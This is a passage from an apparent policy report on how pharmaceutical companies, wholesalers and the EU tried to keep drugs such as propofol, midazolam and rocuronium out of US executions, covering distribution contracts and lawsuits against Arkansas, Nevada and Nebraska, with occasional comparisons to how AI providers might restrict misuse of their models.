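Sales for executions were worth almost nothing to the manufacturers. States used pentobarbital in eighteen executions in the first half of 2011. At one 5-gram dose per execution and Ohio's price of $2,158 per dose, those sales came to about $39,000. Wiinberg called the drug "financially irrelevant" to Lundbeck.

In 2014 the German asset manager DJE Kapital sold all its shares in Mylan, worth $70 million, because Mylan would not guarantee to keep its paralytic, rocuronium bromide, out of executions. Reprieve had alerted DJE to the issue. DJE's managing director told NBC News that holding such shares would cause problems with clients (*Drug Maker Mylan Takes $70 Million Hit*).

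DJE sold its shares to other investors, so Mylan did not lose the $70 million. Mylan did not change its policy for about another year, during which the Dutch pension fund ABP also sold its remaining shares, worth about €9 million.

Pressure also came from the Dutch government. Mylan had moved its headquarters to the Netherlands for tax reasons, which allowed a lawyer to complain to the Dutch office that handles cases under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Mylan answered in April 2015 that the measures he wanted were beyond its control, according to the OECD's *Mylan N.V. and an individual, Mr. Bart Stapert*. Five months later it adopted them, limiting certain products to selected customers, banning resale to prisons for lethal injections, and warning that it would stop supplying these products to anyone who broke the rules (Mylan, 2015).

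Lundbeck had also taken about five months to go from saying it had no control to running a control programme. Neither company could control every vial, but both were wrong to conclude that they could do nothing. The Dutch case gives some support to Gibson and Lain's view that European norms drove the restrictions, although here a European government applied those norms through a complaints procedure rather than an export ban.

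American companies had reasons of their own, including the risk of lawsuits. The family of Dennis McGuire, an Ohio prisoner who gasped for more than 20 minutes during his execution, sued Hospira because the state had used the company's drugs. Companies could also object to the misuse of their products without opposing the death penalty. Akorn's spokesman said the company respected "the will of the people" in states with the death penalty.

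Kent Scheidegger of the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, a supporter of capital punishment, said that Pfizer had "caved in to pressure" when it adopted its restrictions. Maya Foa of Reprieve said that Pfizer had wanted a solution from the moment it bought Hospira. Both accounts could be true, because by 2016 two dozen other companies had already imposed similar restrictions and a company that refused would have stood out.

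### Virginia's two purchases from Cardinal Health

Virginia bought Mylan's rocuronium from Cardinal Health. The sale did not breach Mylan's contract restrictions because it took place before they existed, according to documents described in AlterNet's *Nothing Good Happens in Secret* (2016). Mylan asked the state for assurances about how it would use the drug, got no reply, and demanded the vials back. Virginia used some of them to execute Alfredo Prieto on 1 October 2015, the day after Mylan published its policy. The remaining vials were usable until 2017.

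Distribution controls failed the following year, when Virginia bought about $340 worth of rocuronium from Cardinal, this time made by X-GEN Pharmaceuticals. CBS News' *Execution costs spike in Virginia; state pays pharmacy $66K* reported that an X-GEN executive was surprised to hear of the sale and said the company had tried to put controls in place. It is unclear whether Cardinal ignored an instruction or never received a clear one.

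Several companies made rocuronium, so Mylan's contract could keep the drug from Virginia only if the other companies' contracts worked too. Refusals could still make executions much more expensive. In early 2015 Virginia could buy all three drugs in its protocol for about $525 per execution. It later paid a compounding pharmacy $66,000 for enough of the two drugs other than rocuronium to carry out two executions.

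### Following one order

Suppose a prison pharmacy wants rocuronium for an execution, and the manufacturer has a distribution contract like Pfizer's. If the pharmacy still has vials from before the restriction, it doesn't need to order more, so no wholesaler gets a chance to refuse. The manufacturer can offer a refund for the vials, as Akorn did, but otherwise it has to wait for them to expire.

If the storeroom is empty, the pharmacy orders the drug through the account it uses for ordinary medicines. The wholesaler can catch the order if its computer flags purchases of that drug by prisons. But someone has to set up the flag for every restricted product from every manufacturer, and if they miss one, the order ships automatically. The price won't raise suspicion either, because $340 buys enough for two executions.

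When an order is flagged, the wholesaler should ask the buyer to certify that the drug is for patient care. An honest official who knows about the execution will refuse, but a dishonest official will sign, and so might a pharmacist who doesn't know what the drug is for. The wholesaler could also ask why a prison that performs no surgery needs a paralytic, but that question is less useful for a sedative such as midazolam, which has more uses in ordinary care.

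If the wholesaler refuses, the prison can try another wholesaler or a hospital. A clause like Par's should stop a second wholesaler from getting the drug, though Hospira admitted that "gray market" resales could still get around its controls. Lundbeck's form bound every hospital that bought pentobarbital, but Pfizer's conditions applied to direct buyers, so a hospital supplied by a wholesaler may not have agreed to any restrictions. In 2014 a Louisiana hospital sent a prison 20 vials of hydromorphone without realising that the state wanted them for an execution. One official said the hospital would never have sent them had it known.

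Once the drug has shipped, the manufacturer can still find the sale in its distribution records and punish the wholesaler, as Fresenius Kabi did when it suspended a distributor over propofol sent to Missouri. After reviewing Mylan's case in 2017, the Dutch office urged drug companies to check regularly that their controls were working, according to OECD Watch. Punishing one wholesaler could make the next more careful, but it doesn't bring the vials back, and the manufacturer has to know who sold them. When reporters found that Arkansas had a paralytic made by a Pfizer subsidiary, the state's secrecy left the seller unknown, and Pfizer responded by reminding states of its policy. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017) reported that the company asked Nebraska to return drugs that year. If a state refuses, the manufacturer's remaining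 option is to sue, as other companies did in Arkansas, Nevada and Nebraska.

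## Missouri's plan to use propofol and the threat to hospital supplies

In April 2012 Missouri replaced its three-drug execution method with a single large dose of propofol, because manufacturers had begun to forbid the use of the three earlier drugs in executions. No state had ever executed anyone with propofol, which was the most widely used anaesthetic in American hospitals.

*Another manufacturer blocks drug for execution use* (Zagier, 2012) reported that Missouri had executed 66 people between 1989 and 2005 but only two since then. In August 2012 the state's attorney general asked the Missouri Supreme Court to set execution dates for six more prisoners. The court said it was premature to set dates while it was unclear whether the state could get propofol.

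### The carton of twenty vials

Most American propofol came from the German company Fresenius Kabi. On 28 August 2012, its US arm told health care providers that it would no longer sell the drug to retail pharmacies or third-party distributors, so that less of it could reach prisons. It also cut the number of its own distributors to 14 and barred them from selling to corrections departments, according to KRCU's *Mo. To Return Some Of Potential Execution Drug Supply, But Questions Remain* (2013).

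The restrictions failed within a month. In late September Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana distributor, mistakenly sent Missouri's corrections department a carton of 20 vials of propofol. Fresenius Kabi stopped supplying the distributor with the drug on 1 November. A Morris & Dickson salesperson spent that day at the state prison in Bonne Terre trying to get the carton back, and learned that only the director of corrections or the governor could approve its return. CHEManager's *Fresenius Kabi Blocked Shipments to U.S. Distributor After Drug Sent For Executions* (2013) quotes an email in which one of the distributor's vice presidents then pleaded with the director for help and warned that the suspension would affect thousands of patients at more than 600 hospitals. Missouri kept the vials for another eleven months.

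The shortage he predicted did not happen, because Fresenius Kabi delivered propofol directly to the hospitals. The company audited Morris & Dickson and resumed shipments to the distributor in mid-March 2013, after four and a half months. An AI provider could probably also suspend a reseller without cutting off the reseller's other customers, if it can serve them through its own API. But suspending Morris & Dickson put no pressure on Missouri, which already had the vials.

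Missouri also found another seller, Mercer Medical, which sold the department 400 millilitres of propofol in June 2013 for a little over $2,000. Hospira, which had made the drug, said that Mercer was not an authorised distributor. "It is unclear where they got it, but it wasn't from us," a Hospira spokesperson told The Missouri Times. By September 2013 Missouri had enough propofol for the two executions it had scheduled, of Allen Nicklasson on 23 October and Joseph Franklin on 20 November, and for one more.

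### What hospitals stood to lose

*Propofol use in execution stirs concern* (Salter, 2013) reports that American hospitals and clinics used about 50 million vials of propofol a year, in roughly four-fifths of all anaesthetic procedures. Other reports give 50 million as the number of uses, not vials. Fresenius Kabi made about 85% of the US supply in Europe, and some reports put the European share at nearly 90%.

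American factories could not easily have filled a gap that size. Hospira, the only other company distributing propofol in the country, had run out for part of 2012. Scientific American's *Bid to Use Common Anesthetic for Executions Threatens U.S. Patients* reports that federal regulations make the drug difficult to manufacture in the United States. The American Society of Anesthesiologists said that earlier shortages had led to longer recovery times, medication errors and deaths.

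The EU was considering whether to add propofol to the drugs that need an export licence. Fresenius Kabi said on a website it had set up about the issue that it would then need a separate licence for every shipment, and that each could take three to six months. If European shipments had stopped completely and hospitals had no reserves, they would have been short about 11 million vials after three months and about 21 million after six. These are worst cases, but Missouri needed at most a few dozen vials for each execution, so the possible harm to patients was far out of proportion to the amount of the drug in dispute.

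The FDA was worried too. Its spokeswoman called propofol "a critical need" and said the agency was considering how best to approach European officials.

### How the EU could put pressure on Missouri

An export control could not take back vials already in Missouri, and the Hospira vials had come from a domestic manufacturer anyway. The EU therefore had no direct way to stop Nicklasson's execution and could only restrict the much larger supply that went to hospitals.

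Returning the German vials would not have removed this danger. Fresenius Kabi's spokesman said that EU rules "do not make a distinction on the source of a drug" when officials consider export controls. An execution with Hospira's propofol could therefore have led to export controls on Fresenius Kabi's supply.

That gave doctors a reason to object whatever they thought of the death penalty. Governor Jay Nixon's office received several dozen letters and messages, many of which expressed little opinion on capital punishment, according to Death Penalty News' *Missouri Gov. Nixon received health concerns over execution drug* (2013). The Missouri State Medical Association warned of a "catastrophic nationwide shortage". The dean of the medical school at Washington University in St. Louis wrote that its physicians had performed 53,733 surgeries the year before, that nearly all the procedures requiring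 anaesthesia had used propofol, and that the drug had no acceptable substitute. Germany's human rights commissioner, Markus Löning, told Nixon that an execution with propofol would "almost certainly lead to strict export controls".

Nixon supported the death penalty, and 59 men had been executed during his sixteen years as attorney general, so he could easily have ignored a German official who opposed capital punishment. Missouri's anaesthetists were harder to ignore because they were asking him to change the drug rather than spare the prisoner.

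### Nixon changes his mind

On 7 October 2013 Nixon said the state was "resolute" that the courts should settle the matter. Two days later the Missouri Department of Corrections (2013) announced that it would return the German vials to Morris & Dickson and that the rest of its propofol came from a domestic manufacturer. Hospira also asked for its vials back. On 11 October Nixon halted Nicklasson's execution and ordered the department to find a different form of lethal injection.

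Missouri seems more likely to have returned the carton because of publicity than because of the distributor's email, which Dyer (2014) credits in *The slow death of lethal injection*. The state had ignored the email for eleven months, and it gave way in the same week that it released its propofol records to the American Civil Liberties Union, which had sued for them.

The threat to hospitals seems to have been the main reason Nixon then abandoned propofol altogether, though his motives are hard to establish. His statement of 11 October, which Flatland's *Gov. Jay Nixon stops plans for execution* (2013) prints in full, referred to public health and to "the issues that have been raised", but not to the EU. He later said that growing concern about the drug's availability for surgery had convinced him that the state needed to change, though he may have preferred saying that he had listened to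 doctors to admitting that he had given in to Europe. That week he also faced a lawsuit by nearly two dozen prisoners and awkward questions about Mercer Medical. But Missouri went on to buy its next execution drug from a supplier it refused to name, so embarrassment about a source was probably not enough to make the state give up propofol.

### Would the EU have carried out the threat?

David Lubarsky, who headed anaesthesiology at the University of Miami's medical school, thought so. "The European Union is serious," he told Scientific American, pointing to the loss of thiopental. The EU had put barbiturates on its list after American states used them in executions, and in September 2013 its spokeswoman said that the propofol review was in its "final stages". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), published three months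 after Nixon's decision, would have made the list cover goods that a country with the death penalty had approved or used for executions. Under that approach, officials could have restricted propofol simply by applying their own rule, without any wish to punish American patients.

But thiopental was a weaker precedent than Lubarsky suggested, because neither Britain nor the EU had ever controlled exports of a drug that millions of American patients were getting from Europe. American hospitals lost thiopental when Hospira could not give Italy the guarantee it wanted. That was eleven months before the EU listed the drug, so by then they had no European supply for the EU to restrict. Britain did control exports of propofol to the United States from August 2012, but the Export Control Organisation (2012), the British licensing body, had found that trade to be "negligible".

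The EU's spokeswoman told Salter that hospitals would need authorisation but that supplies "would still be possible", so the EU was not threatening a ban. *European Union tightens rules on export of death drug* (Carreau, 2012) notes that the 2011 text adding barbiturates had already said that medicines developed for anaesthesia should not face a complete export ban. Dyer therefore overstates the danger in saying that the United States "narrowly escaped a catastrophic embargo". The most alarming forecasts came from Fresenius Kabi, which had sales to protect.

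The EU probably would have listed propofol, but a long cut-off was unlikely. A licence that takes three to six months delays a shipment without cancelling it, and a manufacturer can apply in advance, so any shortage should have been worst in the first few months. That was still a serious risk, and Missouri could easily avoid it by switching drugs, since naming a replacement took the state only eleven days. A threat that isn't very credible can still work when complying is that easy.

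### Was it fair to patients?

The EU was controlling its own exports, and nobody disputes that a government may refuse to supply drugs for an execution. Missouri knew the likely consequences well in advance and had other options. Milder measures, such as Fresenius Kabi's contracts and Morris & Dickson's pleas, had already failed. No patient went without propofol because of the threat.

The objection to the control is that it would have seriously harmed patients who had no part in Missouri's decision. Most of them lived outside Missouri, many in states with no death penalty. Jerry Cohen, a former president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, said that losing thiopental had been a fairly minor inconvenience because doctors could use propofol instead, but that many uses of propofol had no substitute. The control would have come too late to save Nicklasson, and it would have done little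 to prevent later executions because Fresenius Kabi was already trying to keep its propofol out of prisons.

Missouri and the EU would have shared responsibility for any shortage. Missouri would have triggered the control, but European officials would have decided how quickly to license shipments to hospitals. The Commission's own 2014 proposal said that its controls should not prevent the export of medicines for legitimate treatment. By that standard, the EU could fairly warn Missouri but would have been wrong to allow a shortage that faster licensing would have prevented.

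But the warning had force because licensing was slow. If hospitals had been sure of getting their propofol on time, the doctors would have had little reason to write to Nixon. A control that places no burden on legitimate users also gives them no reason to pressure the buyer.

The EU has since taken steps to reduce the risk to hospitals. Manufacturers and national authorities had told the European Commission that the licensing system was "unnecessarily cumbersome", and the rules adopted in 2016 included global authorisations, which let companies with good distribution controls export without applying for each shipment. If a state chose propofol today and the EU listed it, Fresenius Kabi could presumably keep supplying hospitals with much less delay, and doctors would have less reason to fear shortages. In *Pharmaceutical Products and Lethal Injection*, the company still gives possible EU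 sanctions as one reason for its restrictions and says that it takes no position on capital punishment.

### Where the threat stopped working

Missouri was vulnerable to pressure because most of the propofol supply came from one company in Europe and hospitals had no good substitute. On 15 October 2013, four days after Nixon's decision, Florida became the first state to carry out an execution with midazolam. Many companies made that drug, and a Hospira spokesman said European regulations "aren't an issue" for its supply, so surgeons in Florida had no comparable reason to complain to their governor. Likewise, an AI company's threat to withdraw a model from a whole government over one use would put pressure on that government only if many officials depended on the model and had no alternative nearly as good.

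The threat changed only Missouri's choice of drug. The EU never listed propofol, and hospitals kept their supply. On 22 October the state chose pentobarbital, which it would get from a compounding pharmacy. It used the new drug to execute Franklin on 20 November, the date it had set when it still planned to use propofol, and Nicklasson on 11 December, seven weeks after his original date, according to Courthouse News. Missouri then aimed for one execution a month. By July 2014 it had carried out eight, according to federal appeals judge Kermit Bye's dissent in *Zink v. Lombardi* (2014).

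## Drug companies sue Arkansas, Nevada and Nebraska

In 2017 and 2018, a wholesaler and several manufacturers asked courts to stop three states from using drugs the states had already bought for executions. Arkansas and Nebraska carried out executions anyway, but Nevada had to call off its execution.

### Suing a buyer who never signed anything

A contract binds only the parties that made it. If a wholesaler breaks its agreement with a manufacturer by selling to a prison, the manufacturer can sue only the wholesaler for breach, because the prison never promised the manufacturer anything.

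American courts have also been unwilling to let a seller's conditions follow goods from one buyer to the next. The Nevada Attorney General's Office's *Petition to Dissolve Stay of Execution Under NRS 176.492* (2018) relies on a 1901 Massachusetts case about a medicine called Phenyo-Caffein. Its maker required buyers to agree not to resell it below a set price. Another company, which knew about the condition, bought a large quantity through a middleman and planned to undercut the price. The court refused to stop the company because the maker's rights came from a contract the company had not signed. Restrictions on land can bind later owners, but buyers can look those up in a public register.

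A drug company without a contract to enforce can instead sue for replevin, a claim to recover goods that someone else wrongfully holds. The company must show that it owns the drug or has a right to possess it, so if it has already sold the drug, it has to explain why the sale didn't end its rights.

Fraud is one possible explanation. A thief can't pass on ownership, so the owner of stolen goods can generally recover them even from an innocent buyer. A person who obtains goods by fraud does get ownership, but the seller can cancel it until someone else buys the goods in good faith. Federman (2017) applied the same protection to a herd of cattle in *Sweetwater Cattle Co. v. Murphy*. The first buyer's cheques bounced, but he could still pass good title to Sweetwater, which had bought the cattle from him in good faith.

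The companies therefore wanted to prove that the states had acted in bad faith. But bad faith may not be enough for a manufacturer. If a prison deceives a wholesaler, the wholesaler has the obvious right to undo the sale. The manufacturer, which sold the drug to the wholesaler, must show that it kept some right of its own.

An AI company has a contract with every customer of its own API, so it would face the drug makers' problem mainly when selling through a reseller.

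### McKesson sues Arkansas

McKesson had the advantage of having sold directly to the state. Lain recounts that in April 2017 Arkansas planned to execute seven prisoners in eleven days, before its drugs expired. One of the drugs was the paralytic vecuronium bromide, made by Pfizer and supplied by McKesson. According to YubaNet, the dispute concerned ten vials.

Rory Griffin, deputy director of the state's corrections department, later admitted in court that he had deliberately avoided a paper trail when he ordered the drug. He had arranged the purchase partly by text message with a McKesson salesman and hadn't kept the messages. The salesman, who still had them, testified that Griffin never told him the drug was for executions (FindLaw describes the hearing). McKesson alleged in its complaint that the department had let it believe a physician wanted the drug for medical use.

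When McKesson found out, it asked for the vials back. In statements that month, McKesson (2017) said the department had promised to return them and that the company had then paid a full refund. The department never returned the vials, so Arkansas had both the drug and the refund.

McKesson asked the court to cancel the sale, arguing that either the state had misled it or it had been mistaken about what it was selling. It also sought the return of the goods (replevin) and claimed that the state was keeping a benefit it had no right to (unjust enrichment). Fierce Pharma reported that Pfizer had accused McKesson of breaking their contract by making the sale, so McKesson had to explain its own conduct too. Suing Arkansas was one way to show that the state had deceived it.

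On Friday 14 April, a judge ordered the state not to use the vecuronium. The next day a federal court halted the executions for other reasons, and McKesson withdrew its request. According to the Nevada petition, the Arkansas Supreme Court threw out the judge's order on the next court day and later barred him from death-penalty cases because it considered him biased against capital punishment.

McKesson sued again on 18 April, and a second judge, Alice Gray, granted a new order the following day. Arkansas argued that it had no other vecuronium and nowhere to buy any, so the order amounted to a stay of execution, which Gray had no power to grant. McKesson replied that the order covered only its own vials and left the state free to use other drugs or methods. The state Supreme Court had suspended the order by 20 April. Arkansas then used the vecuronium in four executions.

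Nevada later read too much into this outcome when it argued that it showed a drug distributor could not use replevin against a state, even one it had sold to directly. The Arkansas Supreme Court suspended a temporary order within hours or days, and the lawsuit went back to Gray, who refused in July to dismiss it. It ended without a trial in April 2018, and only because the vecuronium had expired and both sides agreed nothing was left to decide.

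The state had its own complaint about how Gray ran the case. A law that took effect on 5 April 2017 let defendants in certain civil cases move them to another county, and Arkansas asked for a transfer on the day McKesson filed its second suit. In a concurring opinion in *State of Arkansas v. McKesson Medical-Surgical, Inc*, state Supreme Court Justice Womack (2018) criticised Gray for granting McKesson's order without ever ruling on the transfer. McKesson accused the state of seeking a friendlier court in a rural county.

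### Alvogen stops an execution in Nevada

Nevada's supply of the sedative diazepam expired in 2018 while the state was preparing to execute Scott Dozier, who had given up his appeals and asked to die. Nevada replaced it with midazolam made by the generic-drug company Alvogen and ordered from Cardinal Health on 9 and 10 May.

In April, Alvogen had written to the governors, attorneys general and prison directors of all the death-penalty states that it strongly objected to the use of its products in executions. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Nevada Execution Halted* (2018), Alvogen also complained that Nevada had the drug shipped to a state office more than 200 miles from the prison to make the order look medical. The state said it had bought the drug in the ordinary way from its usual medical supplier.

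Alvogen might not have found out in time without a separate lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union of Nevada, which sued for the state's purchase records on 3 July. A judge ordered their release within days. Alvogen sued on 10 July, the day before the scheduled execution. The next morning Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez temporarily barred the state from using Alvogen's midazolam in an execution. She described the issue as a company's right to decide not to do business with anyone, including the government. Nevada had no substitute for the midazolam, so the execution could not go ahead.

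On 28 September, after a week-long hearing, Gonzalez replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial. The Death Penalty Information Center (2018) reports that she found Nevada had acted in bad faith and obtained the drug through "subterfuge". The prison pharmacy director, Linda Fox, had reacted to Alvogen's objections with "Oh shit". Fox then asked the prison director whether to order more midazolam, because she was sure Cardinal would cut her off once the press found out. Gonzalez concluded that the state knew it was not allowed to buy the drug for an execution and so was not a good-faith purchaser.

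The judge also accepted that executions would damage the companies' reputations in ways that money could not repair. She expected lost sales and licensing deals, weaker recruitment, higher financing costs and investors selling their shares. Nevada fairly objected that Alvogen couldn't name a single customer it stood to lose, but the risk from investors was real, since two large European funds had already sold their shares in Mylan over the same issue.

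### Why Sandoz and Hikma lost

Two other manufacturers had joined the case. Sandoz made the paralytic that Nevada planned to use, and Hikma made the opioid fentanyl. Gonzalez found that prison officials knew both companies prohibited using their drugs in executions, and that an execution would harm both companies' reputations. She was "disturbed" by how the state had bought the paralytic and said it had acquired the fentanyl illegitimately. But she refused to protect either company because there was no evidence that either had sales controls with Cardinal when Nevada bought its drug. Alvogen's contract with Cardinal did bar sales for lethal injection.

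It is less clear when that contract took effect. Nevada's petition, filed two months before the injunction, quotes an Alvogen vice president as saying that the company and Cardinal signed the restriction on 28 May, almost three weeks after Nevada's first order. Before then, he had only been under the "impression" that Cardinal wasn't selling midazolam to prisons. He also said that Nevada ordered more on 29 May, though the state pointed out that the record contained no invoice for that order. By September, Gonzalez had heard more evidence, and she found that Alvogen had put controls in place before it started selling midazolam. If the state's dates were right, her distinction between Alvogen and the other two companies would hold only for the vials ordered on 29 May.

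Nevada also had a serious objection to the injunction's legal basis. Cardinal had not stolen the midazolam or obtained it by fraud, so it owned the drug and could pass full ownership to Nevada, whatever Nevada knew about Alvogen's wishes. The buyer in the Phenyo-Caffein case had also known about the maker's conditions. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ruled against another medicine maker even though the company alleged that a wholesaler had obtained its products through false statements.

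In those cases, manufacturers were trying to control resale prices, and courts had reason to object because this reduced competition. A court might view a limit on lethal use more favorably. But the petition also quotes older authorities that reject restrictions on the use or resale of goods in general. Cardinal would have had a more straightforward claim than Alvogen because it was the party Nevada had dealt with.

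The Nevada Supreme Court never settled the question. Dozier hanged himself after the courts halted his execution. The court's *Order Dismissing Appeals* (2019) noted that the state had no execution scheduled and that the midazolam would expire by the end of January 2020. The court therefore cancelled the injunction and dismissed the state's appeals as moot, though Alvogen could ask for another injunction if it needed one.

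In April 2020 the three companies and the state settled. According to the Death Penalty Information Center (2020), Nevada agreed to return the drugs, which had all expired, for a refund of the purchase price. Sandoz and Hikma thus got what Gonzalez had refused them, but only after the state could no longer use the drugs.

Nevada kept looking for other drugs after the settlement. In 2021 Hikma demanded that the state return ketamine it had bought for the planned execution of another prisoner, Zane Floyd.

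### Fresenius Kabi fails in Nebraska

Fresenius Kabi sued Nebraska on 7 August 2018, a week before the state planned to execute Carey Dean Moore. The company said two of the four drugs, the paralytic cisatracurium and potassium chloride, were its products and that the state must have obtained them improperly. Its contracts barred authorised distributors from selling to prisons. It told Fox 13 Now (2018) that neither it nor those distributors had sold to the corrections department, so the seller was probably unauthorised.

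Nebraska refused to name its supplier or the manufacturers. Fresenius Kabi had fairly good evidence that it had made the potassium chloride, because no other company made vials of the size the state had, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmaker Sues Nebraska as 15 Death Penalty States Oppose Ruling* (2018). It had weaker evidence about the cisatracurium. "If they're not our drugs, tell us," its lawyer said in court, adding that the case would then be over.

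The corrections director, Scott Frakes, swore that the drugs came from a licensed American pharmacy, that he knew of no fraud or deceit by the state, and that his department had done nothing to get around the company's controls. The department also had no contract with Fresenius Kabi. The company could not test these claims quickly because Kopf (2018) had denied its request for early access to the state's evidence in *Fresenius Kabi USA, LLC v. State of Nebraska*. Alvogen, by contrast, had purchase records before it sued and later had a week of testimony.

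On 10 August Judge Richard Kopf refused to order a halt to the execution. Before granting such an order, courts weigh any harm the claimant would suffer without it that money could not repair, the harm the order would do to others, the claimant's chance of winning at trial, and the public interest. Kopf found that all four favoured the state.

Kopf thought the damage to the company's reputation was too speculative. Nebraska's lawyers had pointed out that only the lawsuit publicly linked Fresenius Kabi to the execution (MPR News, *Nebraska carries out 1st execution using fentanyl*, 2018). Kopf also said the company would struggle to win unless Frakes was lying. A delay would also have seriously harmed the state's plans, because the potassium chloride expired on 31 August. Frakes warned that losing the drugs could in effect turn Moore's sentence into life in prison.

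Kopf gave particular weight to the public interest. Nebraska's legislature had abolished the death penalty in 2015, and voters had restored it by referendum the next year. Courthouse News reported that the judge would not let "corporate self-interest" override the voters' decision. He also considered Moore, who had spent nearly four decades on death row and wanted the sentence carried out.

The company appealed, arguing that Kopf had treated a business concern as a ploy against the death penalty. The Eighth Circuit upheld his decision on 13 August in *Fresenius Kabi USA, LLC v. State of Nebraska* (2018). It accepted that the company took no position on capital punishment, but said that Kopf was right to consider the effect on the execution. It added that the company's failure to prove irreparable harm was enough by itself to defeat the request. Nebraska executed Moore the next day.

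A manufacturer that stays silent can't stop the execution, but if it sues, Kopf's point about publicity lets the state blame the lawsuit for any damage to the manufacturer's reputation. Nebraska's secrecy might not have lasted, though, because newspapers and the ACLU were already suing for the purchase records and had won in a lower court. Gonzalez did not have to predict whether the purchase records would come out because Nevada's were already public.

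### The states' case against the lawsuits

The states mainly argued that they were carrying out lawful sentences. Their legislatures had authorised the death penalty, juries had imposed it, and prisoners had had years of appeals. Nevada said that victims' families had an interest in seeing a sentence carried out on time, and that a company with no part in the criminal case should not be able to stop an execution at the last minute. Fifteen states signed a brief supporting Nevada.

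Nevada also warned that Alvogen's theory had no obvious limit. If a drug manufacturer could sue, so could the makers of the syringe, needles and gloves, or even the chef who cooked the last meal. Nevada argued that Alvogen would benefit from suing whether it won or lost, because the lawsuit improved its image while the state bore the burden of the delay. If the company had a grievance, Nevada said, it should sue its distributor.

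Some of the objections were based on state law. Nevada's statutes list six situations in which an execution must be stayed, and a company's lawsuit is not among them. Alvogen had relied partly on a law that makes people liable for harm when they unlawfully supply controlled drugs. The state replied that legislators had passed that law for cases where adults give alcohol or drugs to teenagers, and that it doesn't apply to government bodies. Nevada law also expressly allows a prison pharmacy to supply controlled drugs for an execution, which makes it harder to call that use improper.

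Finally, the states invoked sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. Gray rejected this defence in Arkansas, and Nevada raised it in a footnote but asked its Supreme Court to decide the case on other grounds. Since neither state's highest court ruled on immunity in these lawsuits, a company with an excellent contract could still lose to a state on that ground, although a private wholesaler could not use the same defence.

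The democratic objection is strongest when a state has no other way to carry out a death sentence. The companies asked for particular vials back, not a ruling against capital punishment, and a business can normally choose its customers. But when every approved manufacturer refuses to supply execution drugs, an order about one company's vials can stop all executions in the state, as it did in Nevada. The legislature can still authorise another method, but that takes time and lets private companies decide which methods remain available.

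The objection is weaker when officials hide what they are doing, because a state's right to carry out a sentence doesn't obviously include a right to mislead its suppliers. Arkansas and Nevada could have told their suppliers what the drugs were for and accepted a refusal.

### What a seller must do before the sale

The Nevada case offers the clearest guidance because one judge compared three manufacturers with the same buyer and wholesaler. Only the company that proved it had a restriction won. A manufacturer should have a written ban in its wholesaler's contract before it ships any of the drug, and keep the signed copy. A public policy or an unwritten understanding is unlikely to be enough.

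A company should also tell likely buyers about its restrictions directly. Alvogen's letters didn't bind Nevada, but they made it much harder for the state to say it had bought the midazolam in good faith. Records that trace individual vials would help too, because Kopf would not act for a company that couldn't prove which drugs were its own.

A signed statement of purpose would be even better. The evidence against Griffin and Fox was largely about what they had left out of their orders, so the companies had to argue that these omissions were deceitful. If a buyer must certify that a drug is for patient care, as Pfizer requires of government buyers, an official who wants it for an execution has to make a false statement. Lundbeck's 2011 system went further because every buyer entered into an agreement with the manufacturer itself. None of the three lawsuits tested an agreement like that.

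Even a well-prepared seller needs to learn of the purchase before the execution. Alvogen found out less than a week beforehand, and only because someone else had forced the state to open its records.

After that, the drug may expire before the state can use it. Gonzalez never held a full trial, but her orders kept the midazolam out of use until the state had little time left to use it. In Nebraska, the expiry date helped the state instead, because Kopf knew that even a short delay could leave it without usable potassium chloride. The weights of a downloaded AI model don't expire, so a temporary order against someone misusing them would only postpone the use, and the developer would eventually have to win at trial.

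## Compounding pharmacies supply Texas and Missouri in secret

In November 2013, Missouri began using pentobarbital that a pharmacy had made from its ingredients. No manufacturer could argue that this drug was its product, as Fresenius Kabi and Alvogen could about the vials in a prison's storeroom.

### Why the manufacturers' contracts don't reach a compounder

A manufacturer needs FDA approval before it can sell a drug, but nobody could run clinical trials on a medicine that a pharmacist mixes for one patient. The FDA therefore doesn't check a compounded drug's safety, effectiveness or quality before sale, and the states do much of the supervising. Denno (2014), a law professor who studies execution methods, called the state rules "paltry" and noted that they vary by state. FDA inspectors have found compounders that sterilised with toaster ovens and kept pet beds near sterile areas, according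 to NPR's *Unmarked cars and secret orders*. Denno thought new federal legislation might make it much harder for states to get compounded execution drugs, but Texas and Missouri kept getting them.

Lundbeck, Akorn and Pfizer wrote contracts that restrict the sale of a finished product. A compounding pharmacy doesn't buy that product, so it never agrees to the restrictions, and the manufacturer has nobody to suspend or sue. A customer who downloads an open-weight model avoids a closed model's terms in much the same way.

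Individual pharmacists can still refuse to supply drugs for executions. Worth Rises, a nonprofit that campaigns against the exploitation of prisoners, lists the American Pharmacists Association and the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding among the professional bodies that oppose the use of healthcare products in executions. But a state can obtain the drugs if just one pharmacist disagrees and is willing to supply them.

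### Missouri puts its supplier on the execution team

When Missouri announced its switch to pentobarbital in October 2013, it also said that it had added a compounding pharmacy to its execution team. State law already protected the identities of team members, so the corrections department could hide its supplier's identity without a new law.

Secrecy didn't protect Missouri's first supplier, The Apothecary Shoppe in Tulsa, Oklahoma, for long. Missouri paid the pharmacy in cash. According to the Death Penalty Information Center (2018), the state had never licensed it, and it had acknowledged almost 2,000 breaches of health and safety rules. KCUR's *Why it's getting harder for Missouri to keep its lethal injection drugs* (2022) recounts that local reporters published the pharmacy's name and Missouri had to find another supplier. The state still executed nearly one prisoner a month through 2014,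 so the change can't have delayed executions much.

Missouri then obtained a court order that spared it from naming other suppliers. In 2018, one of the reporters, Chris McDaniel, identified the replacement as Foundation Care, a compounding pharmacy in the St. Louis suburbs. The FDA had classified Foundation Care as "high risk" because of repeated serious violations. Missouri had used the pharmacy's drugs in seventeen executions between 2014 and 2017.

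McDaniel's search took three years and two failed lawsuits over public records. By the time he published, a subsidiary of the health insurer Centene had bought the pharmacy. Centene said the pharmacy had not supplied execution drugs since the purchase and never would. The secrecy had therefore lasted long enough for Missouri's purposes. In 2022 the department's spokeswoman told KCUR that the execution protocol still barred her from naming the supplier, and that she didn't have access to it anyway.

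### Texas brings the ingredient to the pharmacy

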